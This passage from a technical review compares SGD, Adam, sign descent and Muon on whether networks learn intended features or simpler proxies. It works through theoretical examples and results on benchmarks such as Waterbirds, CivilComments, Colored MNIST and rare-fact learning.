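Vasudeva and colleagues give such a reason for a two-layer network and three clusters of points in a plane. In one configuration they plot, the negative examples are centred on (−0.375, 0), and the positive examples are split evenly between clusters centred on (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3). Each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.1. Horizontal position x₁ separates the classes fairly well, but vertical position x₂ adds information, because a point far above or below the horizontal axis is probably positive. The best classifier therefore has a bent boundary and labels a point positive roughly when 2x₁ + |x₂| > 0.

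Each hidden neuron has a weight vector w. It outputs w·x when this is positive and zero otherwise, and a fixed coefficient a, either +1 or −1, determines whether the network adds or subtracts the result. For the proofs, they use a linear loss, −y times the network's output, and assume unlimited data. Gradient descent then moves each neuron in the direction

a × average of (y x), counting only examples with w·x > 0

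A neuron with a = +1 thus moves towards the positive examples that activate it and away from the negative ones. The upper and lower clusters both pull it to the right, but in opposite vertical directions. When the neuron points almost directly right, both clusters activate it almost fully and their vertical pulls nearly cancel.

For a neuron pointing 10° above the horizontal, the paper's formula gives a horizontal pull about 31 times as strong as the vertical one. Gradient descent moves the neuron in that proportion, turning it closer to the horizontal, where the vertical pulls cancel more completely. Vasudeva and colleagues proved that in the limit of very small steps (gradient flow), every neuron ends up on the horizontal axis, pointing right if a = +1 and left if a = −1. The network then uses only x₁, and its boundary is a vertical line.

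Sign descent ignores the 31-to-1 ratio. If the upper cluster activates the neuron even slightly more than the lower one, the vertical pull is positive, and the vertical weight grows as fast as the horizontal one. A neuron with a = +1 therefore ends up pointing 45° upwards, or 45° downwards if it started below the axis. For a neuron with a = −1, the vertical pull points back towards the axis. Sign descent overshoots the axis at every step, so the vertical movements cancel and the neuron ends up pointing left.

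In a large network, about a quarter of the neurons point up and to the right, a quarter point down and to the right, and half point left. Consider a point just left of centre, with |x₂| larger than |x₁|. It activates one of the diagonal groups and the group pointing left, so the output is proportional to

¼(x₁ + |x₂|) − ½(−x₁) = ¼(3x₁ + |x₂|)

Sign descent therefore classifies such a point as positive when 3x₁ + |x₂| > 0, which is close to the best rule. The point (−0.05, 0.3) is much closer to the upper positive cluster than to the negative one. Gradient descent classifies it as negative because x₁ is below zero, but sign descent correctly classifies it as positive.

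Vasudeva and colleagues also proved that the bent boundary has a lower test error than the straight one under certain conditions on the spacing and shape of the clusters. The advantage was small in their experiments, between about 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points, because few test examples fell between the two boundaries. The advantage would matter more with test data that contained many such examples.

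These proofs cover sign descent, but another theorem covers Adam with momentum when β₁ and β₂ are both close to 1 and each cluster shrinks to a single point. With the cluster centres given above, about 30% of neurons end up pointing diagonally under Adam or sign descent, compared with 15% under gradient descent. Gradient descent also learns something about the vertical feature in this version, so the difference is one of degree.

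This mechanism is separate from gradient starvation. Starvation cannot occur under a linear loss, because an example's gradient does not shrink as its margin grows, but gradient descent still drops the vertical feature. Both effects could occur in ordinary training. With logistic loss and a finite sample, Vasudeva and colleagues again found a straight boundary for gradient descent and a bent one for Adam. Adam's boundary bent less when they trained on batches of 50 examples than when they used all the data at each step.

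As in linear models, the result for sign descent depends on how the features line up with the input coordinates. Suppose the centres are (−0.5, 0), (0.4, 0.3) and (0.4, −0.3), with the same spread, and the whole dataset is rotated by 45°. By the same formula, the pull is stronger along the direction that was horizontal before the rotation than along the one that was vertical, whichever way the neuron points. Both coordinates of the pull therefore have the same sign, so every step of sign descent runs exactly along the originally horizontal direction. Sign descent then learns a straight boundary, although it learns a bent one on the unrotated data.

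Harshay Shah and colleagues applied a random rotation to their synthetic data, which may partly explain why Adam did not help. Rotation cannot explain every such failure, because Pezeshki and colleagues also changed the coordinate system of the crescents, and the boundary still stayed nearly straight.

### Images with an added shortcut

Vasudeva and colleagues first tested their prediction on images of handwritten digits. They put a red 2 × 2 patch in the corner of every 0 and a green one in the corner of every 1 and 2, then trained two-layer networks with SGD and with Adam to separate the 0s from the other digits. At test time they swapped the colours. The SGD network classified 66.6% of the images correctly, compared with 86% for the Adam network. The SGD network's predictions also matched those of a linear model on 95.5% of the test images, compared with 84% for the Adam network.

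This is a clear advantage for Adam, but either the simplicity of the features or the number of pixels they cover could explain it. The patch occupies four pixels and the digit many, and sign descent favours spread-out features even in linear models. Testing a patch spread thinly over the whole image would help separate the two explanations.

The stacked images are a harder test. The digit matches the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, and the vehicle always matches it. Vasudeva and colleagues trained two sizes of a standard image network, ResNet, from random starting weights and averaged over five runs:

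| Network | Digit matches label | Worst-group accuracy, SGD | Worst-group accuracy, Adam | Decoded accuracy, SGD | Decoded accuracy, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95% | 0.81% | 14.17% | 71.04% | 84.66% |
| ResNet-18 | 99% | 0.00% | 0.20% | 60.42% | 71.37% |
| ResNet-34 | 95% | 0.24% | 9.60% | 59.25% | 82.68% |
| ResNet-34 | 99% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 47.60% | 69.11% |

The best worst-group accuracy in the table is 14.17%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing, so even that network relied heavily on the digit. When the digit matched 99% of the labels, Adam's advantage in worst-group accuracy disappeared.

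Adam's advantage in decoded accuracy was much more consistent, at 11 to 23 percentage points in all four comparisons. The networks trained with Adam represented the vehicles better, but their last layers still gave the digit too much weight. Adam would therefore most benefit someone who later retrains the last layer on balanced data. The paper gives only one initial learning rate per optimizer for this experiment, so some of the gap may come from the choice of learning rates.

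### A complex rule with an easy first step

For a task with an exactly defined intended rule, Vasudeva and colleagues turned to a synthetic dataset that Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, had designed. Each example has 50 inputs, each either +1 or −1. The label depends on eight of them through a "staircase" function: it is +1 if

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₈ ≥ 0

and −1 otherwise. A ninth input, the proxy, matches the label 90% of the time, and the other 41 are irrelevant.

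Test accuracy was 89.58% with SGD and 97.87% with Adam, at the lowest training loss that both reached. Since the proxy alone gives about 90%, the network trained with SGD did no better than one that ignored the intended rule. When the last layer was retrained to predict the intended rule, the correlation between its output and that rule (the decoded core correlation) was 0.51 for SGD and 0.87 for Adam. The corresponding figure for the proxy was 0.78 for SGD and 0.36 for Adam.

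Networks trained with either optimizer learned the proxy early in training. Those trained with Adam later lost most of it as they learned the intended rule, while those trained with SGD kept it. By the end of training, the Adam networks had reached 99.22% accuracy and the SGD networks were still at 89.54%. Stopping training early could therefore remove much of the benefit Adam showed in this experiment.

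Unlike the image experiments, this comparison included a search over learning rates for each optimizer, but the size of the gap depended on the random starting weights. The figures above come from the setting with the largest gap of the four tested. In the other three, Adam led by only 1.7 to 3.1 points, with SGD reaching between 95.0% and 96.1% and Adam between 97.3% and 98.1%. Extending the rule to nine inputs widened the gap again, with SGD at 83.47% and Adam at 94.22%.

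Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, point out that the staircase rule's first and lowest-order term, x₁, carries information about the label on its own. When x₁ is +1, the label is +1 about 77% of the time, and when x₁ is −1, the label is equally likely to be +1 or −1. A network can therefore learn x₁ first and then improve its predictions by adding x₁x₂ and later terms. Many intended rules may not allow this kind of step-by-step learning.

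The opposite extreme is parity, where the label is the product of all the relevant inputs and any incomplete set of them is no help in predicting it. Zhang and Liu trained small networks on noisy versions of this task. Both Adam and SGD with momentum did well on products of up to eight factors. With ten factors, SGD with momentum reached 84.78% accuracy and Adam 78.14%. With eleven, SGD with momentum reached 63.44% and Adam 55.84%.

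The parity task weakens the general claim that Adam is better at learning complex features, but it does not show which optimizer would rely more on a proxy, because the task contains none. The staircase experiment supports the narrower claim that Adam can move from a shortcut to a complex rule when the rule has simple parts that already predict the label.

### Results on standard benchmarks

Vasudeva and colleagues also compared the optimizers on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. They started from pretrained networks and averaged over four runs. The figures after "±" give the spread between runs, and the average accuracies give every group equal weight:

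| Benchmark | Worst-group accuracy, SGD | Worst-group accuracy, Adam | Average accuracy, SGD | Average accuracy, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 71.95 ± 0.94% | 73.44 ± 2.57% | 85.74% | 86.33% |
| CelebA | 67.64 ± 3.09% | 68.19 ± 2.66% | 93.73% | 94.10% |
| MultiNLI | 54.38 ± 1.59% | 67.21 ± 1.93% | 80.17% | 81.78% |
| CivilComments | 43.72 ± 4.22% | 69.64 ± 2.18% | 72.99% | 83.71% |

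On the two image benchmarks, the differences in worst-group accuracy are 1.5 and 0.6 percentage points, smaller than the spread between Adam's runs. Adam also had a tuning advantage, since it was tried with several settings and SGD with a single published one. These results are consistent with no difference between the optimizers on images, but they count against the common view that SGD generalizes better on such data, because Adam did at least as well.

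The differences in worst-group accuracy on text are much larger, at 13 points on MultiNLI and 26 on CivilComments. On CivilComments, SGD's average accuracy was also 11 points lower, which suggests that it had not learned the task as well. A model that is generally worse at recognizing toxic comments can have lower worst-group accuracy without relying more on mentions of religion or gender. MultiNLI is better evidence that Adam resists shortcuts, because the average accuracies there differ by less than 2 points.

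### When a preference for simple features helps

Vasudeva and colleagues chose settings in which simplicity bias does harm, and they do not claim that Adam is always the better choice. They note that simplicity bias can improve accuracy on data that resemble the training set. Pezeshki and colleagues similarly note that gradient starvation, in which a model ignores weaker features, can prevent overfitting if the dominant feature is also the right one at test time.

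The argument for Adam therefore depends on the proxy being simpler or stronger than the intended feature. That is plausible when the proxy is a coloured patch or a background, but a proxy can also be the weaker feature. Gradient descent's bias then favours the intended feature, while Adam's tendency to learn additional features can lead the model to learn the proxy too. Dragutinović and colleagues found that Adam did worse than SGD in such a case, using digit images with an added pixel.

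## The case that adaptive methods rely more on proxies

Adam moves the weights of weak features as far as those of strong ones. Its defenders say this is why it learns a richer set of features, but it also leads Adam to give more weight to features that fit the training data only by accident. Critics have argued since 2017 that this makes adaptive methods worse.

### Fitting the training data with useless features

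*The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) constructs a problem in which adaptive methods fit every training example but learn almost nothing useful. The labels are +1 and −1. Feature 1 equals the label, and features 2 and 3 always equal 1. Each example also has private features, which are 1 for that example and 0 for every other. Positive examples have one private feature each, and negative examples have five. Only feature 1 helps classify new examples.

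Suppose a linear model starts with all weights at zero and trains with squared error on 60 positive and 40 negative examples. All 100 examples pull the weight of feature 1 upwards. For features 2 and 3, the negative examples cancel 40 of the 60 positive ones, which leaves a pull of 20. Only one example pulls on each private feature. Gradient descent largely preserves these differences in the final weights, while adaptive methods erase them:

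| Feature | Pull at the start | Final weight, gradient descent | Final weight, adaptive methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 (equals the label) | 100 | 0.966 | 0.25 |
| Features 2 and 3 (always 1) | 20 | 0.013 | 0.25 |
| Private feature of a positive example | 1 | 0.008 | 0.25 |
| Private feature of a negative example | −1 | −0.012 | −0.25 |

With the adaptive weights, a positive training example scores 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 1 and a negative one scores 0.25 × (−1 + 2 − 5) = −1, so the model fits the training data perfectly. The model has never seen the private features of a new example, so only the first three features count. A new positive example scores 0.75 and a new negative example scores 0.25, so the model labels both positive. With the gradient descent weights, they score 0.99 and −0.94, and the model labels both correctly.

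Wilson and colleagues proved that Adam, RMSProp and AdaGrad (an older adaptive method that divides each update by the accumulated size of all past gradients) reach the equal-weight solution whenever it exists. They chose the numbers of private features so that it would exist. If negative examples had only one private feature each, equal weights would give them a score of zero, and the proof would not apply.

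None of the useless features is a proxy in the usual sense, because features 2 and 3 do not vary with the label and each private feature predicts the label of only one example. The problem therefore shows memorization more directly than shortcut learning. But the two are connected, because a network that relies on a proxy can fit its training data by memorizing the examples that conflict with the proxy.

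### What more tuning changed

Wilson and colleagues also compared optimizers on image classification, language modelling and parsing, and SGD did best on each task. On CIFAR-10, its test error was 7.65%, compared with 9.60% for RMSProp, the best adaptive method. They tuned the learning rate and its decay but left the other settings at their defaults.

In *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) reran the CIFAR-10 experiment with the original code. They found the same gap with the original tuning, but when they also tuned momentum and ε, all the optimizers reached nearly identical test error. In their other experiments, on images and text, well-tuned adaptive methods never did worse than SGD or SGD with momentum.

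Part of the explanation is that Adam behaves like momentum SGD when ε is large enough to dominate the denominator of its step. The best values of ε in Choi and colleagues' experiments spanned ten orders of magnitude. On ImageNet, they got their best result from NAdam, a variant of Adam, with ε set to 9,475, while the usual value for Adam is 10⁻⁸.

The general claim that adaptive methods generalize worse on ordinary test data has not held up when retested. The question about proxies remains open, because Choi and colleagues measured error only on data that resembled the training set. They point out that a more flexible optimizer, if tuned for a given measure, cannot do worse on that measure than an optimizer it can reproduce. Tuning on ordinary validation data does not guarantee this for worst-group accuracy. Most users also leave ε near its default, where Adam does rescale the update to each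 weight.

### Test data that differ from the training data

In *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) compared adaptive and non-adaptive optimizers on test data that differ from the training data. They trained over 20,000 models with SGD, momentum SGD, Nesterov momentum (a variant that computes the gradient slightly ahead of the current weights), RMSProp and Adam. They used an automated search to tune each optimizer for accuracy on validation data that resembled the training set. The search varied ε between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻³, a wider range than most users try, but they judged these values low enough to keep RMSProp and Adam adaptive.

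The study covers ten benchmarks. Seven are image datasets from the DomainBed collection, in which the test images differ from the training images in style, source, camera location, rotation or colour. The eighth, the Backgrounds Challenge, replaces the background of each test photograph with one from another photograph. The last two are text datasets: CivilComments, and Amazon reviews by users who do not appear in the training set. The study runs two benchmarks with two different networks each, which makes twelve tasks.

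The table gives accuracy on the shifted test data for the best non-adaptive and the best adaptive optimizer on each task. The first two columns show the single best model, which Naganuma and colleagues picked using the shifted test data. The next two show the average of ten models that they picked by validation accuracy, as a developer without the shifted data would have to do.

| Task | Best model, non-adaptive | Best model, adaptive | Picked by validation, non-adaptive | Picked by validation, adaptive |
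|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST (small network) | 40.56% | 89.30% | 10.40% | 10.08% |
| Colored MNIST (ResNet-20) | 33.50% | 31.47% | 11.00% | 10.09% |
| Rotated MNIST | 95.41% | 96.40% | 93.09% | 95.76% |
| VLCS | 99.43% | 99.29% | 98.32% | 96.76% |
| PACS (ResNet-50) | 89.55% | 89.30% | 85.60% | 82.36% |
| PACS (vision transformer) | 91.80% | 91.26% | 90.28% | 90.05% |
| Office-Home | 65.01% | 63.82% | 62.65% | 60.09% |
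| TerraIncognita | 63.21% | 62.31% | 46.84% | 44.48% |
| DomainNet | 62.24% | 58.48% | 58.19% | 55.67% |
| Backgrounds Challenge | 80.09% | 77.90% | 78.99% | 75.55% |
| Amazon reviews | 54.66% | 53.33% | 54.13% | 52.44% |
| CivilComments | 60.07% | 46.82% | 50.40% | 33.13% |

Adaptive methods did worse on 10 of the 12 tasks by the first measure and on 11 by the second. Naganuma and colleagues describe the second result as a comparison at equal in-distribution accuracy (accuracy on data like the training set), but the ten models picked for each optimizer may not have been equally accurate. Naganuma and colleagues also averaged all the models in the highest band of in-distribution accuracy, which matches accuracy more closely, and adaptive methods did worse on 9 tasks in that comparison.

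Most of the gaps are small, ranging from 0.1 to 3.8 percentage points outside the two MNIST datasets and CivilComments. Some also depend on chance or other settings. In a separate test on PACS with three random seeds, Adam's accuracy ranged from 81.20% to 87.06%, and momentum SGD's from 86.47% to 87.74%. On Amazon reviews, Adam matched momentum SGD when the learning rate followed a cosine schedule. The consistency of the result across tasks is stronger evidence than any single gap.

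Two further checks suggest that the rescaling itself is responsible. Naganuma and colleagues first tested whether adaptive methods, which train faster, had trained for too long. Stopping earlier made little difference to these methods on three of the four image datasets where they tried it, and on the fourth, Colored MNIST, it lowered Adam's accuracy on the shifted data. They also raised ε well above its default, which makes Adam less adaptive but keeps the rest of the update rule the same, and Adam's accuracy on shifted data moved towards that of momentum SGD. The result may not extend to AdamW, which has largely replaced Adam in language model training. Naganuma and colleagues tried AdamW only on Amazon reviews, where it and momentum SGD both averaged 53.33%, compared with 52.67% for Adam. Across eight learning-rate schedules, AdamW matched momentum SGD under four, did worse under three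 and did better under one.

Only some of the benchmarks test reliance on a known proxy. A model trained on photographs, cartoons and sketches may fail on paintings because it never learned what a painted dog looks like, even if it used no shortcut. The Backgrounds Challenge tests reliance on a proxy more directly, because it changes only the backgrounds of the photographs. The best momentum SGD and Adam models were equally accurate on the original photographs, but the momentum SGD model was 2.2 points more accurate on the altered ones.

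CivilComments also has a known proxy, the mention of a demographic group, and of the datasets tested it showed by far the largest gap in favour of non-adaptive methods. Overall accuracy was similar for all five optimizers, but worst-group accuracy was lower for adaptive methods, by 13 points among the best models and 17 points among those picked by validation. Momentum SGD beat Adam by 3 to 12 points under all eight learning-rate schedules that Naganuma and colleagues tried.

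These results date from 2022, and the networks are small and old by 2026 standards. In 2025, Vasudeva and colleagues retested only one of the ten benchmarks, CivilComments, and found the opposite.

### Why Colored MNIST is an exception

The largest gap in the table is on Colored MNIST, and it favours adaptive methods. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the proxy is colour. The designers deliberately mislabelled some images, 15% in this version, so a model that reads the digits perfectly scores 85%. Colour matches the label for 80% of images in one training subset and 90% in the other, but for only 10% in the test set.

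When Naganuma and colleagues picked models by validation accuracy, every optimizer scored about 10%, the same as a model that used only colour would. Adaptive methods did better only when the researchers picked the models with the highest test accuracy, and they attribute this advantage to overfitting. Adam went on to memorize the training images, including those with wrong labels, and its test accuracy rose as it did so. SGD did not overfit in this way and kept relying on colour.

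Memorizing the training set can weaken a model's reliance on colour without teaching it to read digits. The ten adaptive models with the highest test accuracy averaged between 52% and 53%, about the same as random guessing. RMSProp's best score, 89.30%, is higher than would be expected from a model that read digits perfectly. A model that used only colour, but with the association reversed, would score 90%, so the RMSProp model probably used colour. With the larger ResNet-20 network, Adam's advantage disappeared. The exception is therefore weak evidence that adaptive methods are better at learning an intended feature.

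### Sensitivity to small changes in the input

Models with similar test accuracy can also differ in how well they handle small changes to the input. In *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) trained networks with SGD, Adam and RMSProp on seven image datasets. The three optimizers gave similar accuracy on unaltered test images, but the SGD networks remained much more accurate than the others when the researchers added random noise or small changes calculated to cause mistakes.

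Their explanation starts from the fact that any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes in brightness (low frequencies) to fine checkerboards (high frequencies). They removed more than half of these patterns from the training images, taking out either the faintest or the highest-frequency ones, and the networks still did well on the original test images. So the removed patterns are largely irrelevant to the task, and training does little to control how a network responds to them.

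Ma and colleagues tested how the networks responded by dividing the frequencies into ten bands and adding noise to one band at a time. Noise in the lowest band hurt all the networks about equally. As they moved to higher bands, the noise soon stopped affecting the SGD networks, but it could still lower the accuracy of the Adam and RMSProp networks considerably, especially on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes.

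A two-pixel example shows how this can happen. Suppose every training image is a multiple of (2, 1), and the output for (2, 1) should be 1. Starting from zero, gradient descent reaches the weights (0.4, 0.2) and sign descent reaches (⅓, ⅓). Both are right on every training image. The direction (1, −2) is irrelevant because the training images never vary along it. If noise adds half of (1, −2) to the image (2, 1), the image becomes (2.5, 0), and the gradient descent model still gives 1, but the sign descent model gives 0.83.

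Gradient descent never moves the weights along a direction in which the data do not vary, because the gradient there is zero. Sign descent changes the proportions of the gradient and so also puts weight on the irrelevant direction. Ma and colleagues analysed the same effect with three pixels. They also showed that among linear models that fit the data perfectly, those with a smaller L2 norm are more robust to perturbations of limited L2 size. Khoury (2019), in *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, had earlier found that the SGD solution to the problem Wilson and colleagues constructed was also the more robust one.

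These robustness results bear only indirectly on proxies. An irrelevant frequency is unrelated to the label, so putting weight on it does not help a model fit the training data, whereas putting weight on a background does. A network can also be insensitive to noise and still rely on the background. The SGD networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds relied heavily on it. The robustness results do add a second way for adaptive methods to put weight on parts of the input that the intended rule does not need. The effect also depends on the kind of disturbance. When Naganuma and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on images with blur, fog and other common forms of damage, the averages were almost the same for momentum SGD (42.89%) and Adam (42.06%).

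### Fairness between groups of unequal size

Research on fairness contains evidence against this position. In *Some Optimizers are More Equal*, Kolahdouzi and colleagues (2025) studied whether the optimizer affects how much a model's performance differs between demographic groups. In a simplified model of training, they found that RMSProp is more likely than SGD to reach a solution that treats the groups alike, particularly when one group is much larger than the other. Adaptive methods also did better in their experiments on CelebA, another set of face images and photographs of everyday scenes. The advantage shrank as the groups became more equal in size.

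The rescaling that Wilson and colleagues criticized could produce this benefit. If a weight matters only for a group that makes up 1% of the data, its average gradient is small, so SGD changes it slowly. An adaptive method enlarges the steps for that weight, but also for a weight that matters only for a single mislabelled example, so rescaling can both help small groups and encourage memorization.

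A model may do badly on a small group just because it has seen few examples, so a gap between groups does not always come from a proxy. Fairness results therefore measure shortcut learning only indirectly. The two overlap on datasets such as CelebA, where group membership can itself predict the label.

Other experiments do not show a consistent advantage for adaptive methods. *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) measures how much longer a network must train before its accuracy on a minority group in an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10 catches up. With AdamW, the extra training ranged from 220% to 465% across five networks at the strongest imbalance, and from 169% to 219% at the mildest. The delays with SGD were similar, although AdamW often reached the target overall accuracy sooner.

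*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that the choice of optimizer affected accuracy and fairness more, and more consistently, than model size or batch size, but the best optimizer varied by dataset. On CelebA, SGD was more accurate than Adam and had smaller gaps between groups, which conflicts with what Kolahdouzi and colleagues found on that dataset. Adam did better than SGD on Fitzpatrick17k, a set of photographs of skin conditions. On Waterbirds, AdamW and AdaGrad did better than both SGD and Adam.

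## The case that the data decide which optimizer does better

In some of the experiments described so far, Adam resists shortcuts better than SGD, and in others it does worse. Dragutinović and colleagues argue that one mechanism can produce both outcomes. Gradient descent learns the strongest feature in the data first, while Muon learns strong and weak features together, and Adam often behaves more like Muon. Which optimizer does better depends on whether the strongest feature is the intended one.

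### The order of learning

The theory behind this argument concerns a two-layer linear network, which multiplies its input by one weight matrix and the result by another. The relationship between inputs and outputs in the training data breaks down into separate components, each with a strength λ that is a singular value of the output-input correlation matrix. The network's strength for that component, θ, starts near zero and reaches λ when the network has fully learned the component.

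Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and both layers start out small and aligned with the components. Each component then grows independently of the others. If it has strength a in each layer, θ = a². With squared error, the gradient for each layer is the remaining error, λ − θ, times the strength of the other layer. The strength a therefore grows at the rate a(λ − θ), and θ grows at the rate 2a × a(λ − θ) = 2θ(λ − θ). Rescaling time removes the factor of 2:

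gradient flow: dθ/dt = θ(λ − θ)

While θ is tiny, it grows exponentially at a rate of about λ, so a strong component takes off long before a weak one.

Muon moves equally far in every direction, so a grows at a constant rate whatever the component's strength. The same rescaling gives:

full-batch Muon: dθ/dt = √θ until θ reaches λ

Here λ determines where the growth stops but not how fast it is. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, give the solutions to both equations, though they also show that noise from small batches can make Muon learn strong components first again. If θ₀ is the starting value, the solutions are:

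gradient flow: θ = λ / (1 + (λ/θ₀ − 1) exp(−λt))

full-batch Muon: θ = (√θ₀ + t/2)², up to λ

Take two components with strengths 4 and 1 that both start at 0.001. Gradient flow has learned half of a component at t = ln(λ/θ₀ − 1)/λ, and Muon at t = 2(√(λ/2) − √θ₀):

| Method | Strength 4 half-learned | Strength 1 half-learned | Share of the weak component learned when the strong one is half-learned |
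|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | t = 2.1 | t = 6.9 | 0.8% |
| Full-batch Muon | t = 2.8 | t = 1.4 | 100% |

A unit of time represents a different amount of training in each row, so these figures show only the order within a row, not which method is faster. When gradient flow has learned 99% of the strong component, it has learned only about 2% of the weak one. Muon increases both at the same speed and finishes the weak one first because its final strength is lower. At that point the strong component also has strength 1, a quarter of its final value.

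Suppose the strong component is the intended feature, the weak one is a proxy, and training stops partway. At the 99% point, a network trained by gradient flow relies almost entirely on the intended feature. A network trained with Muon gives both features equal strength when it finishes learning the proxy, so they cancel out on examples where they conflict. If the proxy is the strong component instead, the gradient flow network relies almost entirely on the proxy, while the Muon network still weighs the two equally. The position's central prediction is that a simplicity bias helps when the intended feature is dominant and hurts when the proxy is.

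In this model the difference is temporary, because both methods end with strengths of 4 and 1. Sabanayagam and Lucey point out that when the data determine a single solution, differences during training cannot show that optimizers are biased toward different solutions. A lasting difference requires training to stop early or several solutions to fit the data, as in the theory of margins.

Sabanayagam and Lucey also found that a network that learns weak components early can still discard useless ones. If the data contain no trace of a component, λ is zero and the network should unlearn whatever it started with. By the equations above, gradient flow takes until t = 1,000 to halve a useless component that starts at 0.001, while Muon removes it by t = 0.06. But real training takes steps of finite size, and Dragutinović and colleagues found that a simplified Muon, with exact singular values and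 no momentum, kept overshooting components it had already learned. The small remaining gradient was mostly noise, and Muon enlarged it to a full-sized step.

The theory applies only partly to Adam. Sign descent follows the same path as simplified Muon when each component has its own coordinate, but the order in which Adam learns components is much harder to derive when they share coordinates.

### One pixel, faint or bright

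Dragutinović and colleagues tested the prediction on a nonlinear network by training a small convolutional network on their images of handwritten digits, in which the position of an added pixel reveals the digit. They used the best learning rate they found for each optimizer. With SGD, accuracy on test images with and without the pixel rose together and diverged only when accuracy without the pixel peaked. With Muon, the two diverged before that peak, so the network already relied partly on the pixel by the time it did best without it.

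By the end of training, on images where the digit and the pixel pointed to different answers, the SGD network followed the digit more often and the Muon network followed the pixel more often. Training the networks for ten times as long gave no sign that SGD's preference would reverse. A simple classifier trained on the last hidden layer could recover either feature from both networks, so both had learned both features, and the choice of optimizer changed how much weight each feature received.

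The most direct test varied the pixel's brightness. SGD reached higher accuracy on digits alone when the pixel was faint, and Muon did when it was bright. This pattern held when the pixel matched the label in only 95% or 90% of the training images. In those versions, brighter pixels reduced SGD's accuracy on conflicting images more than Muon's or Adam's.

This is the clearest evidence for the position, because changing one property of the proxy changes which optimizer does better. But it comes from a small network and an artificial proxy. The brightness comparison also uses each run's peak accuracy on images without the pixel or, in the versions with a weaker correlation, on conflicting images. A developer who did not know about the pixel would not have such a test set, so they could not tell when to stop training to get that peak accuracy.

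*How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) describes another experiment on handwritten digits, this time with a dominant proxy: the colour matched the digit 99% of the time. When the researchers broke the training images down into components, the strongest ones corresponded to colour, while information about the digit's shape was in weaker ones. The position predicts that Muon should do better here, and it did. All the optimizers were almost perfect on images with the usual colour. On images with other colours, Muon improved much sooner than Signum or a version of momentum SGD with steps of fixed length.

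### Rare classes and facts

Learning every component at the same speed also helps with rare classes. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues analysed a simple model of classification in which the strength of a class's component is proportional to how often the class appears, so gradient descent learns rare classes last. They proved that, when the rarest class is rare enough, simplified Muon's advantage over gradient descent on that class grows at least in proportion to training time until Muon has fitted it. The advantage then fades because both methods approach the same solution.

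Their experiments on images showed the same pattern. They trained networks on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which common classes had 20 times as many images as rare ones. Networks trained with Muon were more accurate on the rare classes than those trained with Signum or fixed-length momentum SGD, especially early in training, and about as accurate on the common ones.

Muon also did better than SGD on three datasets with known proxies, but its advantage over Adam was less consistent. On the stacked images of digits and vehicles, Muon led Adam early in training and ended at a similar level. On CelebA the two were about equal after longer training, and on MultiNLI Adam had higher worst-group accuracy. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues tuned all the optimizers extensively on CelebA and MultiNLI, so poor settings probably don't explain SGD's lower scores there.

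Muon has a clearer advantage over Adam in learning rare facts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, trained a language model with 160 million parameters on synthetic biographies of more than 200,000 people. A few people appeared very often and most appeared rarely. With each of the three optimizers tested, the model recalled details such as birthdays and employers almost perfectly for the frequent people. For the rare people, SGD with momentum did poorly, Adam did better, and Muon did substantially better than Adam.

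Wang and colleagues then applied Muon to only some of the model's weights and used Adam for the rest. Most of the benefit came from the feed-forward layers and the value and output matrices in attention, which earlier research had identified as the main places where language models store facts. Using Muon only for the query and key matrices, which determine how much attention the model gives each token, helped much less. On ordinary web text, validation loss was 3.92 with Adam, 3.57 with Muon, and 3.59 with Muon used only for the feed-forward, value and output weights.

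Their theory also explains why Adam is less predictable. They proved that in a one-layer model, Muon learns frequent and rare facts almost equally well however the model represents them. Adam does too if each fact has its own coordinates, but if facts share coordinates, it can learn some much less well than others. Sign descent depends on coordinates in the same way in linear models.

Gradient descent can also learn one part of a fact before another even when all facts are equally common. In *Muon Learns Facts Better*, Li, Di and colleagues (2026) study facts that combine a subject and a relation, such as "France" and "capital", to give an answer, "Paris". When there are more subjects than relations, each subject appears less often than each relation, and gradient descent learns the relation first. For a while, the model can narrow the answer to capitals but can't pick the right one. With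 64 subjects and 16 relations, gradient descent took about twice as long to learn the subject as the relation, while simplified Muon took about the same time for both.

In these experiments on rare classes and facts, the weak component is something the designer wants the model to learn. The theory treats a rare fact and a weak proxy the same way, so an optimizer that learns one quickly should also learn the other quickly. Li and colleagues therefore see no conflict between their results and those of Dragutinović and colleagues. Recalling a fact requires both of its parts, so learning the slower part sooner helps, but on a task with a weak proxy, a model does better if it doesn't learn the weaker component.

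### Rules that extend to unseen cases

Dragutinović and colleagues also tested whether networks find a rule that covers cases missing from the training data. Their routing task is a simplified version of what a model does when it handles text, images and sound. It has seven input sources and seven output destinations. Each source encodes the numbers 1 to 4 in its own way, and the network has to turn each number into a fixed vector, whatever the source and destination. All routes pass through a shared hidden layer. Training covers only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and destination.

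A network can fit these 14 combinations by learning one mapping they all share or by memorizing each combination separately. The network trained with SGD and the one trained with simplified Muon both fitted the training data perfectly, but only the SGD network gave the right output for the combinations it had never seen. The SGD network's hidden layer used about four directions, the number the task needs, while the simplified Muon network's hidden layer used many more.

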